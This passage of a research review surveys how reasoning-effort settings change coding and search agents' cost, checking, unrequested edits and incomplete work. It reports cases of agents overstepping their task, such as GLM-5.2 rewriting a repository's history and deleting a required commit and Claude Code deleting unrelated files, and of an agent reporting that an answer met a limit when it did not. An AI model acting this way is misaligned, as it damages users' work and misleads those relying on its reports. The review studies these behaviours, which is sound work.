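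Higher effort still cost more when the fixes were out of reach. On the always-solved tasks in the corrected version, every model cost about 1.8 to 26 times as much at its highest effort level as at its lowest level with reasoning on. Looking for an existing fix may be what the user wants in everyday programming, but it is a problem in a benchmark because the score is supposed to measure whether the agent can work out the fix itself.

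### With reasoning off, agents may take more steps

Raising effort can reduce the number of actions. On the tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. It also cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off. Turning reasoning off saved on reasoning tokens, but input charges rose from $0.0021 to $0.0258 because each additional call resent the growing history.

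Sun and colleagues propose that agents compensate for less thinking by taking more steps. An agent that reasons about an error message may find the faulty line before it acts. Without that reasoning, it may have to try a change, see what happens and try another.

Extra steps may make up for some, but not all, of the missing reasoning. On the AIME mathematics problems, where the model has to answer in one response, Luna was right 25.3 percent of the time with reasoning off and 75.7 percent at low effort. On Terminal-Bench, where it can take as many steps as time allows, it scored 39.3 percent with reasoning off and 49.4 percent at low effort, a much smaller gap. The tasks are very different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

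Zeng and colleagues found something similar in Kimi K3. With reasoning off, it produced about 12 times as many tokens in its visible responses and tool calls as at low effort on two sets of tasks, one involving software and the other customer service for a shop. It also did more of its interpretation of tool results in its visible output, so some of the thinking may simply have moved there. Turning reasoning on at low effort reduced total token use and slightly improved the success rate. (Sun and colleagues list no setting for Kimi K3 that turns reasoning off, so it isn't clear how comparable this condition is to "none" in other models.)

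### How much of the extra work is waste

Zeng and colleagues define waste as anything the agent could have left out without losing useful work. They had a language model read complete trajectories and mark four kinds of waste: repeating information, fetching the same information again, filler, and detours. A detour is a step that seemed reasonable at the time but turned out to be unnecessary.

One test of the labels removed text that the judge had marked as repetition or filler from Kimi K3's reasoning while the model was working. On SWE-bench Verified, removing 41 percent of the reasoning left the success rate almost unchanged, at 89.5 percent compared with 89.0 percent, while removing all of it reduced the rate to 73.0 percent. On MCP-Atlas, removing 46 percent of the reasoning lowered the success rate from 65.0 to 62.3 percent. These results support the judge's labels for repetition and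 filler, but they don't test its labels for detours, which the judge can often recognise only after the run has finished.

Kimi K3 generated 6.6 times as many reasoning tokens at max effort as at low, and the judge rated 66 percent of its max-effort reasoning as useful. Across the benchmarks, the overall share of waste didn't consistently rise or fall with effort. At higher effort, waste in the reasoning generally increased, mainly because the model repeated itself more, while individual visible actions tended to become less wasteful.

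Even useful-looking work often made no difference to the result:

| Change in effort | Change in success rate | Extra tokens on tasks with the same outcome | Extra tokens on failures that became successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to high | 69.7% to 78.4% | 69% | 27% |
| High to max | No measurable improvement | 81% | 12% |

On tasks that Kimi K3 solved at both high and max, it cost 1.62 times as much at max, but the share of waste rose only from 23.7 to 24.9 percent. The agent took more steps at max, and most of them looked reasonable. Running a test after a correct edit doesn't count as waste under this definition, because the agent couldn't have known the edit was correct without the test.

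A check that leads to no changes can still be worthwhile, depending on how likely it is to find an error, how serious the error would be, and how much time and compute it takes.

### When more checking helps

Agents' first attempts are often wrong, so checking can be very valuable. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on Terminal-Bench, using the same harness as Sun and colleagues. They found the point where each agent first had a complete solution, recreated that solution and ran the official tests on it. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between this first solution and the final one.

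The agents almost always checked their first solution, but their checks detected only 61 percent of the wrong ones. They repaired only 49 percent of the errors they detected, so they fixed about 30 percent of all wrong solutions. The errors they reported were real 93 percent of the time, but solutions that passed the checks were correct only 52 percent of the time.

A second check helps if it can find errors that the first missed. If each check detects 61 percent of errors and the two are independent, together they would detect about 85 percent. Running the same test twice on unchanged code usually adds nothing, because the test will miss the same errors again. Luo and colleagues didn't vary the effort setting, so it's unknown whether agents run better checks at higher effort or just more of them.

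In Weinberger and Hozez's tests on small coding tasks, runs with no redundant checking had a median of 6 tool calls. Runs with a high level of it had a median of 15 and cost 18 times as much, but succeeded about as often. In the most extreme case, an agent reran a set of passing tests six times. A language model labelled the redundant checks, and its agreement with a second model was weak overall, though better on this label. The runs also differed in instructions, model and harness, so repeated checking may not have caused all of the extra cost.

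Writing more tests doesn't guarantee more solved tasks either. When Chen and colleagues told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write new test files, the agent made 35 percent fewer calls to the model and solved 304 of 500 tasks instead of 317. The difference in solved tasks wasn't statistically significant, but a real loss can't be ruled out. The agent could still run the project's existing tests, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if it stopped checking its work altogether.

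The content of a check can matter more than the number of checks. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines failed attempts to write engineering simulations. Many of the agents' tests covered too few cases or looked only for general signs of consistency. In 15 failed attempts, the agent changed its code after testing and submitted it without testing again. Higher effort might prevent some mistakes of this kind, because Opus 4.8 was much more likely to inspect its changes after its last edit at xhigh effort than at low effort.

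An agent can also build its own misunderstandings into its tests. In one project in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), all of the agents' own tests passed, but the finished program could initially build little beyond a simple C program. Using it to build real software such as Linux and PostgreSQL revealed missing features that took about another week to add. Sun and colleagues describe a smaller example from Terminal-Bench, in which GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its answer met a numerical limit, but the answer failed that check in the official test, while its low-effort run passed. GLM-5.2 also checked more at max effort but failed a task because it had rewritten the repository's history.

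Checking can make a run shorter. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a separate verifier chose among five possible actions at every step. This cut the average run from 46.4 steps to 35.9, probably by avoiding some bad steps, and raised the success rate from 75.5 to 76.0 percent. But the whole process cost 2.3 times as much because the system had to generate and score the alternatives.

If a reliable outside check is available, the user can start at low effort and pay for more only when the agent fails. Sun and colleagues used their existing runs to estimate the results of this approach with one retry at the highest effort level. For GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench, it would have raised the success rate from 83.0 to 88.6 percent and cut the cost by 17 percent compared with always using xhigh. All eight models would have solved more Terminal-Bench tasks this way, but four would have cost more.

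Part of the improvement comes from having a second attempt. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 79.9 percent with two attempts at xhigh and 76.8 percent when it started at low and retried at xhigh, but the first approach cost $6.04 per task and the second $3.80. Both approaches need a test that shows whether the first attempt worked, and many everyday requests don't come with one.

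## Whether edits go beyond the request or fall short of it

Few researchers have measured unrequested edits at more than one effort level, and their results conflict. In one test, an agent made narrower changes at higher effort, but in another, an agent at maximum effort rewrote something it had to preserve. The evidence on incomplete work is clearer. On several difficult or open-ended tasks, agents left less undone at higher effort.

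An agent can do too much and too little in the same run, for example by rewriting a file nobody mentioned and still not fixing the bug. Measuring only one can therefore mislead readers about what a higher effort level does.

### Comparing a change with a reference fix

Dividing the number of lines the agent changed by the number in a developer's fix, as in the web shop example, can make useful additions look like overreach. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) gives the example of a function, parse_date, that raises an error on an empty string when it should return None, Python's value for "nothing". The developer's fix adds two lines. The agent makes the fix too, but also adds a type check on the input and a debugging log message, and renames a variable.

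Suppose the agent's fix takes two lines and the three additions take six. The agent has changed eight lines where the developer changed two, a ratio of 4. If it also writes a ten-line test for the empty string, the ratio rises to 9, although many reviewers would welcome the test. Another agent might fix the bug by restructuring the function's error handling in six lines. Its ratio would be 3, but if every other input gives the same result as before, the change is a valid alternative fix, not an overreach.

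Tests inflate the ratio in practice too. Goel and colleagues analysed 7,660 successful trajectories from 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI harness. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, but that ratio counts the agents' tests and leaves out the developers'. Outside test files, the ratio was 1.09. Of the edits that went beyond the needed code, 61 percent were in tests, 13 percent in documentation and 21 percent in code. The added tests caught 68 percent of the small bugs that the researchers planted in the patched code, compared with 46 percent for the existing tests in the same files.

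Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small errors into each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to repair them. Because they had introduced the errors themselves, they knew a minimal fix in advance. They measured excess editing as the share of the function's tokens that the model changed minus the share that the minimal fix changes. In a 100-token function, an excess of 0.20 means roughly 20 more changed tokens than necessary. One bug needed a one-line correction, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks that no test required.

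Three experienced programmers compared 100 pairs of correct repairs, and this measure matched the majority's judgement of which repair was easier to review about 95 percent of the time. A large excess isn't always overreach, though. In a separate check of 100 large but correct repairs, a reviewer found unnecessary edits in 79 and valid alternative fixes in 17, and couldn't decide on the other four.

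### Undoing edits to see which were needed

Goel and colleagues also have a method that doesn't depend on the size of the developer's fix. They split the agent's change into separate blocks, undo one block at a time and rerun the task's tests. If the tests fail without a block, that block counts as needed. The parse_date change has four blocks: the fix, the type check, the log message and the new variable name. Only undoing the fix makes the test fail, so the share of needed blocks is 1/4, or 0.25.

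Real changes contained a much smaller share of unneeded code than this example. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 89 percent of the agents' code blocks were needed, compared with 86 percent of the developers', so by this measure the agents overreached slightly less.

But a test suite can miss behaviour that the user wants. To check, Goel and colleagues had a language model write short scripts that ran the agent's code with and without each apparently unneeded block, as well as the developers' version. For 35 percent of these blocks, the developers' code behaved like the agent's full change, so the agent had probably done something useful that the tests didn't cover. For 45 percent, the developers' code behaved as if the block weren't there, which is better evidence of overreach.

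When the researchers counted the useful but untested blocks as needed, the comparison reversed, and the agents scored 4.5 percentage points below the developers. However, this standard favours developers because it treats their fix as the right answer. The problem would be smaller in an effort sweep, which judges the same model at different effort settings by the same standard.

### Ratings of scope and checks on protected material

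People who know a project can decide in advance how far a change should extend. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks in FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a scope check can limit which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change, and can use a language model to judge whether the edits stay within, say, a single function. If a maintainer makes scope a condition for accepting the change, a working solution that goes too far scores zero.

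A model judge can also take context into account. The judge in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) considers what a reasonable user would expect the change to contain, how easily the user could reverse it, and whether the agent disclosed it. It gives the agent credit for proposing extra work without doing it, and penalises a long series of small unrequested changes. Such a judge can excuse a useful test that would count against the agent in a line ratio, but another judge might assess a reasonable user's expectations differently.

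Checks on protected material leave less room for disagreement, because they test whether the agent changed something it had to leave alone, such as a particular file or an earlier version of the code. They miss damage to anything that no one thought to protect. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents made unintended changes inside functions in up to 59 percent of cases and altered surrounding code that should have stayed the same in up to 21.5 percent. They rarely changed a function's signature, which defines how other code calls it.

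### Overreach at higher effort

One such check caught a clear case of overreach at maximum effort. Sun and colleagues ran GLM-5.2 on sanitize-git-repo, a Terminal-Bench task that involves cleaning up a code repository. At max effort, the agent rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit (a saved version of the project) that it had to preserve, so it failed the task, while its run at a lower effort level passed.

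Rewriting a repository's history changes earlier versions of its files, so it is a more thorough cleanup than editing only the current files. It can also do more damage, because other people may rely on the old versions. A count of changed lines in the current files could miss all of this. The agent ran the task only once at each effort level, so this case shows that overreach can happen at max effort, but not that it is more common there.

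In an article on its own tests of Claude Opus 5, the software company Latitude gives the model's FrontierCode scores as 44.4 percent at xhigh effort and 43.3 percent at max. The gap is small enough to be chance, but Latitude says the benchmark's developer attributes it to unsolicited refactors that Opus 5 made at max effort and lost points for. Anthropic similarly warns that another model, Fable 5, may tidy code without being asked at higher effort.

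FrontierCode could provide much better evidence. For the launch results, Cognition ran each model five times at every available effort level, with scope checks, but reported only the score at each model's best level. That level differs between models. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists GPT-6 Astra at max, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at xhigh and Opus 5 at medium.

The score also depends on whether the code works, whether the agent's tests are any good and whether the code follows the project's conventions, so this result does not show that Opus 5 overreaches above medium effort. A run also scores zero if the agent unfairly consults a source that contains the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for existing fixes far more often at xhigh than at low effort, so a model's score could fall at high effort for this reason even if its edits were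 no wider.

### Narrower changes at higher effort

Latitude's own tests of Opus 5 gave the opposite result. Before the tests, the company had published a prediction that scores would peak at a middle effort level and drop at the top. It ran the agent at all five levels in two conditions. In one, the agent worked on six bugs and could run the tests as it went. In the other, it worked on a single bug and could not see or run the tests, which Latitude used only for scoring.

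| Runs that fixed the bug | Low | Medium | High | xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests available | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Tests hidden | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 8 of 13 |

The hidden-test bug was in a function named `once`, which should make a piece of code respond to an event only one time. The code responded twice if it triggered the same event again. The correct fix was a five-line guard in the function's own file. In the failed runs, the agent diagnosed the problem correctly but rewrote a different file, which distributes events to the whole program, and changed a return value that the hidden tests checked.

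In the successful runs at max effort, the agent reread the function, added the guard and left the other file alone. In one run, it noted that the other file's design looked like a bug but was deliberate. If all the failed runs went wrong in the way Latitude describes, the number that overreached fell from 13 of 13 at low effort to 5 of 13 at max. The failed runs also fell short of the request because they didn't deliver a working fix, so higher effort reduced both problems.

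An agent could perhaps have rewritten the second file without breaking anything, which would be a larger but valid fix. Latitude measured success with tests and read the trajectories to explain the failures, but it didn't measure how much each run edited. The trend across the five levels is very unlikely to be chance, but it comes from one bug, chosen because it was the only one in the set that had ever separated one model from another.

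At higher effort, the runs with the most reasoning also aren't necessarily the narrowest. At max, the failed runs used a median of 10,535 output tokens and the successful ones 8,282. The run that used the most tokens, 21,271, failed. With only 13 runs, this could be chance, or the agent may write more when it is already on the wrong track.

### Mixed results on small repairs

Zhu and colleagues compared models with reasoning on and off. They ran most of the reasoning versions at the highest effort available and did not test every effort level. The models wrote each repair in a single response, without tools, which separates the effect of reasoning from the effect of reading more files.

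When the request was simply to fix the function, reasoning slightly reduced excess editing in most of the models but slightly increased it in Claude Opus 4.7. Its effect on complexity, such as added branches and nesting, varied more. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 added less complexity, while GPT-5.5 added substantially more. A model can therefore change fewer tokens and still leave code that is harder to follow.

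These comparisons cover only the functions that a model repaired correctly both with and without reasoning. That makes sense, because a failed repair that changes almost nothing would otherwise count as restraint. But it excludes cases like Latitude's bug, where the agent failed because it changed the wrong thing.

Small differences between effort levels in a sweep of real tasks also call for caution. Stet's *GPT-5.5 High Regression Check on GraphQL-go-tools* (2026) compares two runs of GPT-5.5 at high effort, about two weeks apart, on 21 tasks from one open-source repository. The agent passed the tests on 19 tasks in the first run and 18 in the second, and Stet rated its change as equivalent to the original on 14 tasks in the first and 12 in the second. The risk rating for the edit footprint rose slightly. Stet evaluates coding agents commercially, and its ratings depend on its own rubric.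 Still, if results vary this much at one effort level, a gap of one or two tasks between two levels means little.

### How much of the extra work stays in the code

At higher effort, agents explore and check a lot more. Goel and colleagues didn't vary the effort setting, but they traced each block of the final change to the step in which the agent wrote it, and their results suggest that exploring and checking leave little unneeded code behind. Of 3,987 unneeded code blocks, the agents wrote about 4 percent (154) while exploring, reproducing the bug or trying things out, and 83 percent while producing the fix itself.

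Edits made after the tests pass also add little to the final change. The agent kept editing in about 62 percent of the runs where its own tests all passed at some point. Among 2,939 such runs where the final change still worked, the later edits altered the program's code in only 208. They affected only tests, documentation or configuration in 1,472, and cancelled out in 1,259. Opus 4.8 could therefore make more file changes at xhigh effort without necessarily producing a wider final change.

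If effort affects overreach, it probably does so mainly by changing how the model designs its fix. An agent that has read more of the project may find a narrower solution, as in Latitude's runs, or more things to improve. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* reports that agents tend to act before they have read or understood the code their change depends on. Higher effort could help with this because it usually leads agents to read more.

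More checking could also remove unneeded code before the user sees it. Goel and colleagues showed models their finished changes and asked them to justify each part and remove any they couldn't justify. About 66 percent of the code blocks the models removed were unneeded, but they caught only 36 percent of all unneeded blocks. The removals also broke 1.8 percent of the working changes. At xhigh, Opus 4.8 usually looks over its changes before finishing, which is a weaker check than having to justify each one.

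On the *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, leading models passed more than 76 percent of the tests, but fewer than 45 percent of their edits were necessary, even when they were instructed to make minimal changes. Letting the models debug in several rounds, or as agents, didn't substantially improve the precision of their edits.

The choice of model can make a large difference to how much unneeded code an agent leaves. In Goel and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved about the same share of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Sonnet 5 left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini 3.7 Flash left 1.23. The harness had very little effect on the share of code that was needed. On the longer tasks in DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code.

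Training may explain some of these differences. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen3 model to repair code. When they rewarded only correct repairs, the model's average excess was 0.189 on types of bug it hadn't seen in training. They then subtracted the excess from the reward, so that a correct repair earned 0.1 minus its excess, while a failed repair earned −0.2. A correct repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore earned less than a failed one. The average excess fell to 0.050, and the share of correct repairs rose from 73.5 to 78.2 percent.

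This fits the earlier suggestion that a model can keep a habit of making unneeded edits if training doesn't penalise them. The experiment had no penalty on tokens, so it doesn't show whether such a habit would become stronger at higher effort levels.

### Work left undone at low effort

Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, had agents build the same application from one detailed specification. The application was a shared board where a team can post and discuss comments in real time. A person checked each version against 14 requirements and described any faults to the agent without suggesting fixes.

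Claude Opus 4.7 did much better at xhigh effort than at high:

| Effort and instructions | Runs | Everything worked first time | Faults fixed after one corrective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18 | 5 | 16 |
| xhigh | 18 | 16 | 3 |
| High, with a short design instruction | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| xhigh, with a short design instruction | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Most of the failures were in getting the application to run, not in missing features. At high effort, 13 of the first 18 versions ran in Docker (software that packages an application with everything it needs) on the first attempt, compared with 17 of 18 at xhigh. An application that won't start falls short of the request even if the agent wrote every requested feature. At xhigh, the user had fewer faults to report, and the runs cost only 9 to 29 percent more.

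The last two rows make this result less certain. Mehta added a one-paragraph instruction to make the interface look polished, and almost all the benefit of xhigh disappeared. Perhaps the agent paid less attention to the setup when it was also working on the design. But six of the original 18 runs at xhigh had a much longer design prompt, and at least four of those worked the first time, so extra design work alone doesn't explain the drop. Mehta also ran the short-instruction versions later than the others, and six runs per row is a small sample.

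This comparison covers two fairly high effort levels and leaves out low and medium effort. It also doesn't count unrequested edits, which would be hard to define for an application built from scratch. For example, the specification doesn't set how many files the agent should create.

*AI4AI-Bench* includes the lower levels. Agents have four hours to improve the training algorithm in a research repository and may change almost anything except the final evaluation. A language model read each submission and judged whether it changed how the AI model learns or only adjusted how the training run proceeds, for example by making it longer.

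| | None | Low | Medium | High | xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions that changed how the model learns | 8% | 39% | 33% | 49% | 65% | 64% |

The request was to improve the algorithm, so a submission that only extends the training time is a timid answer to it. By this standard, agents underreached less at higher effort. (The "none" column covers only GPT-5.6 models, since the Claude models started at low, so part of the jump from none to low may come from the different mix of models.)

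Agents at low effort were also more likely to deliver nothing usable. Of the 19 attempts that scored zero, 12 were at the two lowest effort levels and two were at the two highest. Eight of the 19 ended without a usable change to the code, and the other 11 produced code that ran but didn't yield a valid model.

The median number of lines the GPT-5.6 models edited also rose, from 18 with reasoning off to 246 at max effort, though the task invited ambitious changes. Submissions that changed how the model learns scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the others. On this scale, the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. Stronger models made such changes more often, which may account for some of the difference.

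More ambitious work didn't always lead to higher scores. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.288 at medium effort and 0.225 at max, and none of the five systems tested at several effort levels improved with every increase. Each system attempted each task only once per level, so these differences are uncertain.

Only higher effort helped with Latitude's hidden-test bug, but it raised the average cost of an attempt from about $0.08 at low to $0.39 at max, and the agent still failed 5 of 13 times. When the agent could run the tests, it fixed every bug at low effort for about $0.13, and max effort nearly doubled the cost without changing the outcome. Supplying a reliable test may therefore be a cheaper way to avoid this kind of underreach than raising the effort level.

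### How much depends on the request

One *AI4AI-Bench* task was to improve a program that prunes a language model by removing its less important weights. The original program did this in a single pass. One agent replaced it with a three-stage process that also retrained the model, and reduced the prediction error (measured as perplexity) from 53.4 to about 13. The benchmark rewarded this, but a user who had asked for a small correction to the pruning step could reasonably call it overreach.

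Telling an agent what it is allowed to do can greatly reduce overreach. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested agents on pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether they stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code took out-of-scope actions, such as deleting unrelated files or changing settings the user never mentioned, in 17.1 percent of cases without the statement and in none with it. A comparison of effort settings that spells out every limit might therefore find no overreach at any setting, even if the same agent often overreaches on ordinary, less complete requests.

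A general instruction to preserve the code also helps. Zhu and colleagues added an instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible" to their request. The average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell for all 50 model settings they tested. For GPT-5.5 at high effort, it fell from 0.299 to 0.159. The share of correct repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. Asking for a small change is more reliable than adjusting the effort, because turning reasoning on made edits smaller for some models and larger for others.

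Latitude suspects that higher effort pushes an agent further toward whatever its instructions emphasise. In its prompt, Latitude told the agent to change as little as possible and warned that unrelated edits might fail the hidden tests. The agent may have followed that instruction more carefully at max effort. FrontierCode's task descriptions are deliberately short, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent has to work out what the maintainer wants. This leaves more room for interpretation, so extra effort might lead to extra refactoring.

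This would explain why Opus 5 seems to make narrower changes in one test and wider ones in the other. It would also fit the larger edits in *AI4AI-Bench*, where the instructions encouraged ambition. The GLM-5.2 case is harder to explain this way without knowing how clearly the agent was instructed to preserve the history. When the prompt in Zhu and colleagues' tests included an instruction to preserve the code, DeepSeek V3.2 made larger edits with reasoning on than with it off, so the explanation doesn't hold for every model.

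Present evidence suggests that higher effort tends to keep edits from falling short of the request when the task is hard for the model and there is no easy way to check the result. It may also keep edits from going beyond the request when there is a clear limit on the change. On a loosely specified task, higher effort makes the agent more likely to do the whole job, but the user can be less sure where it will stop.

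Latitude estimates that testing its explanation would cost about $7. The agent would attempt the same hidden-test bug at each effort level, with and without the instruction to change as little as possible, and the researchers would record whether it fixed the bug and which files it changed. If Latitude is right, the agent should rewrite the second file less often as effort rises, but only when the prompt includes the instruction.

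## Web search and browsing agents at different effort settings

Search agents run more queries at higher effort, and the increase can be far larger than in coding agents. In the clearest test, two open-weight models made about 2 searches per question at low effort and 18 to 24 at high effort, and they answered more questions correctly at high effort. The evidence on agents that operate websites is weaker, because researchers have mostly recorded whether these agents succeeded and what they cost, and much less about what else they did on the site.

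### What breadth means on the web

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest train from Lyon to Turin on Friday. The agent can explore more by running more queries, opening more results, or comparing prices from more sources before it answers. It could also create an account on a booking site, submit the user's email address to get a discount code, or reserve a seat. These actions go beyond exploration because they change something, and the user asked only for a price.

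As in coding, one count, such as steps taken, is a poor guide to another, such as pages visited. For instance, an agent that controls a browser might need six steps to enter cities and a date on a single page.

### Answering from memory at low effort

At low effort, Claude Fable 5.1 searches less often and is more likely than Fable 5 to skip the search altogether and answer from memory. Anthropic suggests either raising the effort for the affected turns only, or telling the model to search whenever a question centres on a name it doesn't confidently recognise or one from a fast-moving field such as AI. The suggested instruction includes a warning that partial background knowledge makes an out-of-date answer sound authoritative. For example, an agent asked for the newest version of a programming tool might confidently name last year's.

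Claude Haiku 5.5 may also skip searches at low effort when it has a long agent prompt. Anthropic recommends running it at low effort for chat and short tool tasks, and at high effort for knowledge work and longer agent tasks. Anthropic doesn't say how often either model skips a search it should have made.

### Search counts at low, medium and high effort

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how reasoning effort affects search. It used 830 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find but easy to check. The agents searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents instead of the live web, so the same material was available at every effort level. People had checked which documents contained the evidence for each answer, an average of about six per question. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of each of five documents.

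The researchers ran OpenAI's two gpt-oss models at all three effort levels. The table shows the results with the better of two search engines, which matches documents by meaning.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, searches per question | 1.9 | 13.6 | 23.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, evidence documents found | 17.4% | 41.3% | 49.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, correct answers | 13.4% | 29.9% | 34.6% |
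| gpt-oss-120b, searches per question | 2.2 | 9.6 | 18.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, evidence documents found | 22.5% | 43.5% | 52.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, correct answers | 24.9% | 37.6% | 42.9% |

The smaller model made almost 13 times as many searches at high effort as at low, and the larger one made about 8 times as many. Coding agents typically took about 1.7 times as many actions at xhigh as at low. Their increase may be smaller partly because a coding agent has to open files, edit them and run tests even at low effort, whereas a search agent can guess an answer after one or two queries.

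The extra searches helped less at higher effort. From low to medium effort, gpt-oss-20b made about 12 more searches per question and gained 16.5 percentage points. From medium to high, it made about 10 more and gained 4.7 points. This diminishing benefit fits the simple reward rule described earlier, though neither result shows how OpenAI trained the models.

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, repeated the test with gpt-oss-20b and got similar results, with 2.1, 13.2 and 26.3 searches and 15.2, 32.9 and 36.0 percent of answers correct. They ran each configuration once, but the two studies agree closely enough that the rise in searches is unlikely to be due to chance.

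Higher effort also gives the model more time to think about what it finds, so the sweep can't show how much of the gain came from searching. Finding the evidence seems to be the main difficulty, because gpt-oss-20b answered 90.4 percent of the questions correctly when Lu and colleagues gave it all the relevant documents.

### When better searches beat more searches

A better search engine can improve accuracy more than a higher effort level. With a keyword-based engine, gpt-oss-20b at high effort made 26.9 searches per question and got 21.1 percent right. With the better engine at medium effort, it made half as many searches and got 29.9 percent right.

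The wording of the query matters too. Lu and colleagues added the agent's current reasoning to each search query. With this change, gpt-oss-20b at its usual medium effort answered 36.1 percent of the questions correctly, using 13.0 searches per question. High effort without the change gave almost the same accuracy but took about twice as many searches.

More searches can't always make up for weak retrieval. The same researchers kept the questions in English but replaced most of the evidence with translations into 11 other languages. When all the evidence for a question was in one language, the agent at high effort averaged 28.7 searches and got 15.2 percent right. It had done just as well at low effort with two searches on the original documents.

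At a given effort setting, agents often search more when they get the answer wrong. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), which tests agents on questions about Korea with a limit of 10 searches, GPT-5.5 averaged 7.1 searches when it was right and 9.2 when it was wrong. Harder questions probably explain much of this, since an agent that can't find the answer keeps looking. Doubling the limit to 20 lowered one model's accuracy by 1 point and raised another's by 4. Raising the limit differs from raising the effort setting, though, because it permits more searches without instructing the model to put more work into them.

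The number of searches is also a poor way to compare models. In Chen and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 made a similar number of searches at high effort (18.4 and 21.7), but gpt-oss-120b answered 42.9 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 70.1 percent.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The best-known evidence against high effort comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025). They ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks covering web navigation, coding, science and customer service, with 21,730 runs costing about $40,000 in total. According to the abstract, higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. The detailed result is milder, with equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, each covering a whole benchmark.

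Only one of the four models in these comparisons, OpenAI's o4-mini, ran at both low and high effort. For the other three, all Claude models, the researchers compared no reasoning with a reasoning budget of 4,096 tokens.

Three of the benchmarks involve the web. Online Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, such as applying filters in an online shop. AssistantBench has time-consuming errands that require browsing, and the researchers used 33 of them. GAIA combines web search with reasoning, and they used 165 of its questions. The published results for o4-mini are:

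| Benchmark and harness | Correct, low | Correct, high | Cost, low | Cost, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web, Browser-Use | 18.3% | 20.0% | $201 | $298 |
| Online Mind2Web, SeeAct | 31.7% | 32.0% | $162 | $229 |
| AssistantBench, Browser-Use | 28.1% | 23.8% | $9 | $16 |
| GAIA, Open Deep Research | 47.9% | 55.8% | $81 | $185 |
| GAIA, general-purpose harness | 58.2% | 54.5% | $73 | $59 |

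Accuracy rose in three of the five comparisons and fell in two. With the Claude models added, there are 15 comparisons on web benchmarks, and accuracy rose in 8, fell in 6 and stayed the same in 1. The 15 include three on GAIA that the researchers left out of their main analysis because they hadn't run every model in that harness. The headline result therefore doesn't hold for the web benchmarks taken on their own.

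Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. On Online Mind2Web, no model's accuracy changed by more than 2 percentage points, or six tasks. On AssistantBench, a single task is worth 3 percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run for most configurations.

In the general-purpose harness, Claude Opus 4 answered 30.3 percent of GAIA's questions correctly without reasoning and 64.8 percent with it. This is the largest change, but it probably has a cause other than reasoning, because the model scored 57.6 percent without reasoning in the other harness. The 30.3 percent score may reflect a problem with how the model works with the general-purpose harness.

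The leaderboard doesn't report the number of searches or steps at each effort level, but it does report costs, which may indicate a change in behaviour. Turning reasoning on cut the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from $56 to $16 on AssistantBench and from $415 to $114 on GAIA with Open Deep Research, while its accuracy fell slightly. The agent may have taken fewer steps with reasoning on, as GPT-5.6 Luna did on coding tasks. On AssistantBench, the harness stopped every agent after 20 steps, which left little room for higher effort to widen the search.

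### What newer models have shown since

Higher effort mostly gave better results in later tests, with exceptions. These tests use simulated workplaces or data tasks instead of live websites, so they are only indirect evidence about browsing.

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 600 computer-use tasks in which other agents give them conflicting information. For example, another agent might report that a software update succeeded while a dashboard shows that it failed. The agent being tested has to check the evidence and then fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 13.8 percent of the tasks at low effort, 17.0 percent at medium and 20.8 percent at high. Claude Opus 5 completed 23.5, 25.3 and 25.2 percent, differences within the margin of error. Both models used about 40 percent more tokens at high effort than at low. The researchers told the agents to finish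 within 20 steps, about twice the number in the average worked solution.

On the office tasks in *CoworkerBench* (2026), raising effort from low to the highest setting increased the pass rate by 26.3 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 13.5 points for GPT-6.2 Astra. Across the models tested, higher effort multiplied the number of reasoning tokens by up to 57, but the number of turns by at most 3.8.

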